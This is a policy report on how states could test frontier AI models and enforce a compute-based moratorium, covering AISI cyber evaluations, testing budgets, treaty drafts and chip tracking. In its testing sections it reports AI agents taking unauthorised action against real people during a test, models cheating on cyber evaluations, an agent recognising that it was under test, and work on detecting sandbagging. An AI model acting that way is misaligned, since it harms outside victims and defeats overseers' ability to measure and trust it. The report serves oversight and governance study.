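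Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. At that price, all 12 runs of the newer model cost about $2,000 in model use, far less than the salaries of the people who built the range.

Running such tests safely is harder. In another AISI cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. CyberScoop reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and that it accepted its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. AISI has since tightened its security, and allowed no internet access during the Zero Energy runs. A less experienced agency could easily make the same mistake. Because a public institute is part of the state, a foreign government whose companies were attacked might hold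 the state responsible.

The range used for the Zero Energy result had automated security controls but no defenders watching the network, so the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also made a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The result is good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold when nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that they can break into a well-defended company from outside. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as Thesis9 notes.

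A high score can also be misleading, because a model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To detect cheating, someone has to read the record of the test, which can be hundreds of pages long.

OpenAI made the final decision about GPT-6.2 Astra. It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. OpenAI released the model anyway, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted fuller access.

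AISI ran its tests from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November. AISI may well have shared its findings privately before then, but it published its own report two weeks later. If a treaty required a government to decide before release, officials on this schedule would have four days to understand the results, hear the company's case and issue an order that could survive in court.

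### Public testing bodies today

AISI is probably the strongest public tester. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. AISI reports that it had more than 100 technical staff by early 2026 and that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. According to Computer Weekly, the government announced in July 2026 that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move should bring it closer to the people who would have to act on its warnings.

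The United States has a much larger AI industry and a smaller testing budget. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) reports that CAISI received $10 million of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST. A loan from a technology fund brought CAISI's budget for the 2026 financial year to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress. The think tank puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

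The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic testing and $84 million to do all the work assigned to it under the Trump administration's AI plan. The larger figure includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field. It also covers work that a testing treaty might not require, such as promoting American technical standards. The United States would have to spend $850 million to match the UK's spending as a share of the government budget.

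Even $84 million may be too low, because the costing assumes that evaluations can run for many years without major updates. AISI expected the Zero Energy test to last for some time, but models solved it on first use. An agency whose tests are solved this quickly has to keep paying designers to build harder ones. The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027, close to the estimate for basic testing. FedScoop (2026) reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Many of the governments that a global treaty would bind would struggle to fund even basic testing.

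The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a legal advantage over both. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do it, so the Office does not depend entirely on a developer's goodwill or on its own staff. It still has to compete with the developers for people who can design a test or check a contractor's work.

The international network of testing bodies mostly develops shared methods. According to AISI, members tested AI agents together in 2025 for fraud, cyber risks and leaks of sensitive information, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. Some of the most practical cooperation has been between pairs of members. AISI and CAISI jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. According to CAISI, the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a selection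 of cyber tests. Even two of the best-placed agencies therefore could not run every test they might have wanted.

### What no tester can do reliably

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model fails n independent attempts at a test, the highest success rate p consistent with that record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. After ten failures, p is about 26%, so the model might still succeed one time in four. It takes about 300 straight failures to bring p down to 1%. At $429 a run, GPT-6 Astra's median cost, 300 runs would cost roughly $129,000, which a rich state could afford.

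However, the statistics cover only the prompts, tools and time limits that the testers tried, and a criminal might later find better ones. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities. Such an argument can be convincing for a weak model that fails far easier tasks even with generous help, but it is of little use for models that solve the hardest available test.

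Testers also cannot be sure that a model behaves normally when it can tell it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's work. A model with a reason to hide its abilities would have had the information it needed to do so, although the experiment does not show that this agent would have hidden its own.

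In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. The field has yet to settle on a method that a treaty could prescribe. The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this makes them less safe. For example, a live internet connection makes a simulation more convincing, and it also gives the model a way to reach real victims, as AISI's own incident showed.

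A well-equipped state could still carry out a duty to run specified tests, with a stated budget and number of attempts, and publish the results.

### Relying on other people's tests

A state with no testing body could rely on someone else's test results. This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a model that can take over a network in London can do the same in Nairobi. A human-rights assessment is harder to reuse in another country, since a fraud detector's effects depend on local welfare law, local data and how local officials use the scores.

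Company tests are the easiest to obtain, and they are not always self-serving. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, and AISI's later results were consistent with that warning. But OpenAI also wrote the definition of Critical and chose the safeguards. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, argues that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). One good record does not show that company tests are reliable, because a company under financial pressure might test less thoroughly, and a state with no experts could not tell.

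Private evaluators are more independent, but their results may depend on which test they choose. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. A minister who read only about Zero Energy might think the models could already succeed at any challenge, while one who read only this assessment might think they were still limited.

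Another government's test results are probably the best substitute, and AISI publishes many of its own for free. But the results may arrive after a model's release, and the testing government decides which models and dangers to examine. AISI also works with Britain's security agencies, so it may keep its most worrying findings secret. China is unlikely to accept a British verdict on a Chinese model, and Britain is unlikely to accept a Chinese one.

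Small states with enough chips can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because developers publish the trained weights. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, although it warned that this gap might not hold for the latest jumps in capability. If it holds, testing today's closed models gives other countries a few months' notice of what anyone will be able to download.

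A state that uses such results still needs a few people who can ask how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were on and who was defending the network. It also needs evidence that its own courts would accept. If a small state blocked a release because of a foreign agency's findings, the developer could challenge the decision in court and ask to see the test, which the foreign agency might refuse to hand over.

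## Imposing and keeping a moratorium

After a risk assessment, a government may conclude that it should stop a use of AI altogether. Article 16(4) of the Framework Convention requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another appropriate measure on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party does not have to adopt any such measure. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, each party decides what counts as "incompatible" and whether a ban or a milder measure is appropriate. Parties should keep bans for unacceptable risks, look first for ways to reduce the risk, and review any ban so that they can lift it later.

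Suppose a justice ministry has doubts about software that recommends prison sentences. Three or four officials could assess it in a few weeks. If they concluded in good faith that the existing right of appeal was enough, the state would have complied. If they chose a ban, the government would mostly be instructing its own courts, which nearly any state can do. But the article concerns only uses of AI, so a state could comply fully while a company on its territory trained a dangerous model.

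Calls to halt development itself grew louder in September 2026. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown might be harder to agree on than Cold War limits on nuclear weapons.

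### What a halt consists of

The most detailed draft moratorium is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would let developers train models freely with up to 10^22 FLOP, require approval between 10^22 and 10^24, and ban training above 10^24. Miotti's compute cap treaty and the superintelligence treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website set the ban at the same level.

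| Draft | Ban | Oversight | Who can change the numbers | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP | Safeguards from 10^21 to 10^24 | Parties review them yearly; a future agency would adjust them | None stated |
| Superintelligence treaty | Training above 10^24, or further training of existing models above 10^23 | Review from 10^22 to 10^24; 30 days' silence counts as approval unless the agency asks for more time | A majority of the 15-member Council | Two-thirds of the Council must agree |
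| MIRI's agreement | Same as the superintelligence treaty | Written approval from 10^22 to 10^24 by American and Chinese inspectors | The technical body proposes; the United States and China can each veto | The technical body grants them; the United States and China can each veto |

The compute cap treaty's ban on possession is probably impossible to carry out. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many. The weights of a top open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. MIRI's agreement avoids this problem by leaving existing models legal and limiting only further training on them.

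One advantage of banning possession is that a state can stop a model trained abroad from being sold at home, even though it cannot stop the training. Pearce warns in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that a company could develop a model where the law is lax and profit from it elsewhere. A treaty could get most of this advantage by banning possession only of models trained after the treaty enters into force.

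All three drafts use training compute as the trigger because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Compute is easier to measure, but the result depends on which operations are counted. The compute cap treaty counts operations at 32-bit precision, while developers now do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer, so a literal reading might leave out most of a huge training run. MIRI's agreement closes this gap by converting operations to a 16-bit equivalent or counting them all, whichever gives the higher figure.

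The ban would cover training runs much smaller than today's largest. Scher and colleagues set the cap at 10^24 FLOP because they do not expect models trained below that level with current algorithms to be dangerous, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. The cap is a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which would make them at least a hundred times larger than the cap allows.

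The approval threshold would affect many more people. Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 operations in about a week. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the run costs roughly $8,000, which an ordinary university laboratory could afford. Under MIRI's agreement, a laboratory in Brazil would need an American and a Chinese inspector on site before it could start a slightly larger run. Even if Brazil passed a perfect law, its scientists would still have to wait, because Brazil does not control the approval. The inspectors would also check that the training code uses only methods on an approved list.

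National law would also have to keep up with changes to the thresholds. If the head of the technical body lowered a threshold in an emergency, a party whose constitution lets only parliament create criminal offences might need months to update its law. It could pass a law that refers to whatever threshold is currently in force, but some courts would object to letting a foreign official redefine a crime.

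### What would end a halt

MIRI's agreement has no end date. Amending it would require the consent of both the United States and China, the initial members of its governing council, so either could keep the halt in place. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once research on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) has a track record of several years and experts agree on which methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. The compute cap treaty would let its future agency lift the ban if there is "compelling evidence" that the agency can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

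These conditions require proof that a system more capable than any existing one would be safe. Testers cannot yet prove this even for existing models. A halt could therefore outlast the danger, or leaders under commercial pressure could declare the conditions met when they were not. A treaty could instead halt development for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would write testable conditions. But developers would know the end date, and could stockpile chips and prepare training runs to start as soon as the halt ended.

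A party could also leave. MIRI's agreement allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests, but the country would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A small state might do so under pressure, but the United States or China seems very unlikely to give up its data centres in order to leave.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

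Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed to train equally capable models. If a capability takes C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will take C/g^t after t years. Scher and colleagues use g = 3. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 after ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years, and anyone could then train such a model without asking permission.

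Likewise, a model at today's frontier that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^24 after another hundredfold improvement in efficiency, so a developer could match it without breaking the ban. The list of approved methods might prevent this if inspectors kept the new techniques off it, but the list does not apply below 10^22 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model requiring 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 two years later.

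The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar estimate of about 3.5. Other recent estimates are much higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 when later training is included, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 or 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method.

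| Estimate | g, per year | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | 3 | 4.2 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 6.6 to 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, 80% range | 2 to 50 | 6.6 to 1.2 |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 models | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 1.1 |

MIRI's higher estimate is the right kind for setting a threshold because it measures how little compute a later developer needs to match an earlier model. But the method is noisy. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that compute efficiency improves 240-million-fold per year. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

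Some of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation does not by itself advance the frontier, but it matters a great deal for a halt that leaves existing models in use, because a developer could use a legal frontier model to train a new small one, and nobody would check training runs below 10^22 FLOP.

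A halt might slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as training runs grow. In small experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design rose from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. If that is right, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress and so lower g.

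Counting on this would be risky. The experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, which is where a cap would keep everyone.

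A government could respond by lowering the threshold by a factor of g each year. At g = 3, the approval threshold would fall from 10^22 to about 10^20 FLOP in four years, a run that one H100 could finish in a day and a half. The government would then have to supervise hobbyists as well as companies. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also want a halt that could last for decades. Twenty years at g = 3 would reduce 10^24 FLOP to less than a second's work for a single chip. Progress would surely slow long before that, but a compute threshold alone is unlikely to hold for twenty years.

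### Computation after training

A finished model can be improved by further training, called post-training, which can teach it to reason through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* cites a finding that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer. On science and mathematics tests, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly ten times more training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^25. This is why MIRI's agreement has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models.

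The agreement doesn't limit the compute used for inference. Models often do better with more time and tokens, as AISI found in its cyber tests, so a developer who could not train a larger model could get some of the same benefit by running a smaller one for longer. Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor inference if this makes models dangerous. If such inference takes a great deal of compute, it might be feasible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch.

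MIRI's approach also assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running, a judgement Scher and colleagues made about the models of August 2025. OpenAI has since released a model that it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. If governments decided that such a model was too dangerous to use, a ban on training would come too late. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Inspectors would have to look for far smaller sites, and for copies of the model's weights, which anyone with access could have copied.

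### Restricting research

Because better methods make the threshold less effective, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into them. Their proposed agreement covers research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on distributing training across unmonitored sites and on better AI chips. An international division would class each activity as either banned or controlled, and governments would have to monitor the controlled ones. Parties could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

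Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary. Steady progress would eventually let people develop dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate, and the next such invention might come without warning. A different approach to AI might need very little compute from the start. Barnett, a co-author of the agreement, thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would need at least some limits on research.

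They also argue that inspectors could check compliance, because few people can advance the frontier. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Each country would have an agency that knows the researchers in related fields, penalises violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. An unfamiliar method in the code of an approved training run would be evidence of banned research.

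For a group of this size, the staffing looks manageable. If two officials interview each researcher twice a year, and each interview takes both of them a full day with preparation, covering 5,000 people would take 20,000 working days a year, or about 90 full-time staff. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would take nearly 1,300 staff. But Scher and colleagues estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and interviewing five million would take about 90,000 officials.

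The plan to monitor researchers works best while frontier research needs large teams and huge data centres. As training becomes cheaper, smaller groups can contribute, so officials have more people to watch. Scher and colleagues concede that work on alternative kinds of AI might involve only a few researchers with commonly available hardware. AI systems that do research themselves would weaken the plan further, because tracking people's careers would not reveal work done by software. Epoch AI sees signs of AI assistance at OpenAI. The share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

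Defining the prohibited research is also difficult. A technique that helps a medical model learn from fewer scans may also make a general-purpose model cheaper to train, and its inventor may not know this in advance. The international division could change the definition and give researchers case-by-case answers, but work that was legal when it started might then become a crime before it ended. A country could also read the rules narrowly and let its laboratories continue while claiming to comply.

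Many scientists would object even to a clear ban, because it would restrict teaching and publication. The US has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. If the US signed a treaty banning some AI research, its courts might stop the government from carrying out the ban.

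Interviews and employment records would also give governments a ready-made system for watching scientists, and some governments would use it against critics. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarians could abuse their measures. They propose narrow powers, transparency and multilateral controls, and argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but weaker for someone who thinks it is decades away, who would have to accept certain harm from surveillance now for a distant and uncertain benefit.

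### Three earlier moratoria

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The limits are still zero, and catches have fallen from many thousands of whales a year to at most a couple of thousand. It helped that whaling took large ships, that few countries still did it and that the industry was already in decline. But Norway objected in time, so the ban never bound it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan kept killing whales under an exception for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify, but Japan started a new one, then left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

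The exceptions in MIRI's agreement carry a similar risk. They could cover "safety evaluations", and a developer that wanted to train a large model might describe the training as one. The Commission also struggled to decide when to end its moratorium. It had promised to reconsider the ban by 1990, and in 1994 it met the scientific condition for lifting it by accepting a method for setting safe catch limits. The ban continued because members never agreed on the inspection rules to go with that method, and many had come to oppose whaling on principle.

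Large-scale driftnets, walls of netting that could be tens of kilometres long, killed dolphins, turtles and seabirds along with the intended catch. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly called for a moratorium on their use on the high seas by the end of 1992. The resolution was not binding, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which had the main fleets, largely stopped on time. The United States had threatened trade measures, crews could switch to other gear, and patrol aircraft could spot the nets. A regional treaty for the South Pacific had already set a simple test, a maximum length of 2.5 kilometres.

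Controlling driftnets was harder where many small boats fished close to home. The European Union banned driftnets for tuna and swordfish from 2002, yet its Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that Italy, a rich country with a capable coast guard, had failed to enforce the rules properly. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are more like the high-seas fleets, as long as they need big data centres and few companies can afford them. But the same 10^24 FLOP can train a more capable model every year, whereas a 2.5-kilometre net catches about as much as it did in 1992. Governments also gave up far less by banning driftnets than they would by forgoing more advanced AI.

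The moratorium on geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, is the loosest. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small-scale research in a controlled setting. The decision is not binding, the United States is not a party to the convention, and no one inspects for compliance. In 2012 a private venture put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off Canada to feed plankton. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico.

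Nobody has tried geoengineering on a scale that would change the global climate, but few governments or companies have wanted to, so the moratorium deserves only limited credit. Small teams could afford the experiments, and people could argue over whether a project counted as research or might affect biodiversity. A ban on AI research would also face cheap experiments and disputes over what it covers, and a successful violation could be worth billions of dollars.

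## Counting AI chips and checking what they are used for

To enforce a cap on training compute, governments have to know where AI chips are and what they are used for. Finding chips mostly takes serial numbers, customs records and site visits, which governments already know how to use. Checking use is much harder, because a rack of chips used to train a banned model looks the same from outside as a rack used to answer customers' questions.

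### The world's stock of chips

AI chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates nearly all the leading ones, whoever designs them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore record the serial number of almost every new chip before it reached a buyer. Huawei's chips, about 6% of the total in 2025, come from a separate supply chain, so China would have to let inspectors into the factories that make them.

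Chips already in use are harder to count. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025. Together, these chips provided about 20 million H100-equivalents of computing power, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large data centres represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the deployed total. That implies a world stock of roughly 44 million H100-equivalents, but the true figure could be much lower because some of these data centres were still under construction.

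The stock of chips also grows while officials count it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held for two years, the chips sold during a two-year count would have nearly six times the computing power of the chips that existed at the start. A government short of staff should probably register new chips first, then work back through older ones.

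Counting the chips looks manageable. If there are 20 million chips, with 40 to a rack, and one inspector can check 20 racks a day, the count would take 25,000 working days, or about a year for 115 inspectors. Getting permission to enter the buildings is likely to be harder.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The United States could therefore get a first inventory of most of it by ordering these five companies to hand over their records.

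Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. A treaty that limited the number of chips would therefore be harsher on China than one that limited computing power, so negotiators would have to agree early on which to limit.

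A treaty register of AI chips would need better data than anyone outside the industry has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. That is precise enough to describe the market, but a register would need the manufacturers' own lists.

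### Smuggled chips

The United States has tried to keep track of advanced AI chips since it began restricting their export to China in October 2022, and the results are not encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

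The estimate of diverted chips combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have been diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Two alleged schemes, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for most of that total. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

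Both methods depend on guesses about unobserved activity, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had noticed between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, put its median estimate for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's resale model and the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 both draw on that work.

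Customs data provide a separate check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The gap does not prove smuggling, since customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently. But any two governments could make this comparison with a few analysts, so it would be one of the cheapest duties a treaty could impose.

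Comparing a company's chip purchases with the chips at its sites can also help. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia's own check of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap may have an innocent explanation, but an inspector would know to ask about it.

The agencies that would ask are small. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, had a budget of about $191 million in 2025 and roughly a dozen officers posted abroad to check on exports of all kinds. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme alone diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, 13 times that budget. The countries that smugglers route chips through probably have even fewer specialists, and may have little reason of their own to enforce another country's rules.

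Even a perfect record of exports would miss chips that people rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme requiring cloud companies to identify their clients. Banks already identify their clients to help prevent money laundering, so most states have a legal model to copy.

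### Checking where a chip is

Officials can check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to a server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal makes the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is farther away, because a congested network might have caused the delay.

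*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive, since it reveals only a rough position. A more invasive option is to ask a buyer, at short notice, to send back specific, randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had resold them would struggle to comply. Neither method is yet part of export enforcement, but both could use existing technology or legal frameworks.

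The timing method relies on a secret key inside the chip to prove that the reply comes from that chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's survey of verification methods, identifies protecting this key as the main security problem. Existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state. The method is also useful only if chip owners must take part. Nvidia announced location software in December 2025 but made it optional, so a smuggler would leave it off. The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would require location checks on exported chips.

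MIRI's survey recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, which are hard to detect. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so finding one site may reveal only part of the operation.

### The limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues would require owners to put chips into monitored facilities once a group of them exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. The superintelligence treaty from the If Anyone Builds It website uses the same limit. The reason is how long a small group of chips would take to train a large model:

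T = C / (N × F × u)

T is the time in seconds, C the training compute, N the number of chips, F the number of operations each chip can do per second, and u the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. The table uses F = 10^15 and u = 0.4.

| H100s | Time for 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | Time for 10^24 FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 128 | 2.3 days | 7.4 months |
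| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

Sixteen chips running at full speed would take only a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, but real training is slower. Training at 8-bit precision would roughly halve these times, because an H100 does about twice as many operations a second at that precision and MIRI's agreement counts each 8-bit operation in full.

A single small group of chips is a poor way to break the ban because it would take five years. The limit does much less to enforce the lower threshold, since anyone could pass 10^22 FLOP within three weeks on unmonitored chips. Several small groups could also work together over the internet. About 60 of them would have as many chips as a site that can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, although slow connections would make them less efficient. MIRI's survey warns that advances in such distributed training may force governments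 to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The limit is set in computing power, so it takes fewer chips to reach it as chips improve. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so seven of them reach the limit, and a single server with eight chips of that class would exceed it. Sixteen H100s would cost about $540,000 at the chip's 2022 price. Many universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies can afford that, and they are the owners least likely to have a compliance department.

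A violator needs very few chips by global standards. A thousand H100s are about one in 44,000 of the estimated world stock, and 0.15% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China. Each chip needs around a kilowatt, doubled for cooling and other equipment, so a thousand would draw about two megawatts, which would hardly stand out among ordinary factories. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts, and an electricity company would certainly notice.

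Nearly any state could therefore check import records, investigate discrepancies and require owners to register groups of chips above the limit. But a country with a large technology industry would find it nearly impossible to fulfil a duty to ensure that no such group goes unregistered.

### Methods for checking use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checks on how chips are used into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the work a data centre declares is genuine and within the rules. The second is to detect undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, the paper describes six largely independent "layers" of checks. Three are technical (security features in the chips, taps on the network, and physical sensors) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and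 national intelligence).

They think that a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for one another's failures. They found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but many of these solutions are still only proposals. They expect that violators could evade the technical layers until research and equipment improve substantially. Their scheme is also meant only for uses of thousands of chips over several months, not for a server in a university basement, so it cannot enforce the 16-chip limit on its own.

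The table combines the six layers with two methods from MIRI's survey: on-site inspection and limits on data connections. The ratings for intrusiveness and expertise are partly matters of judgement.

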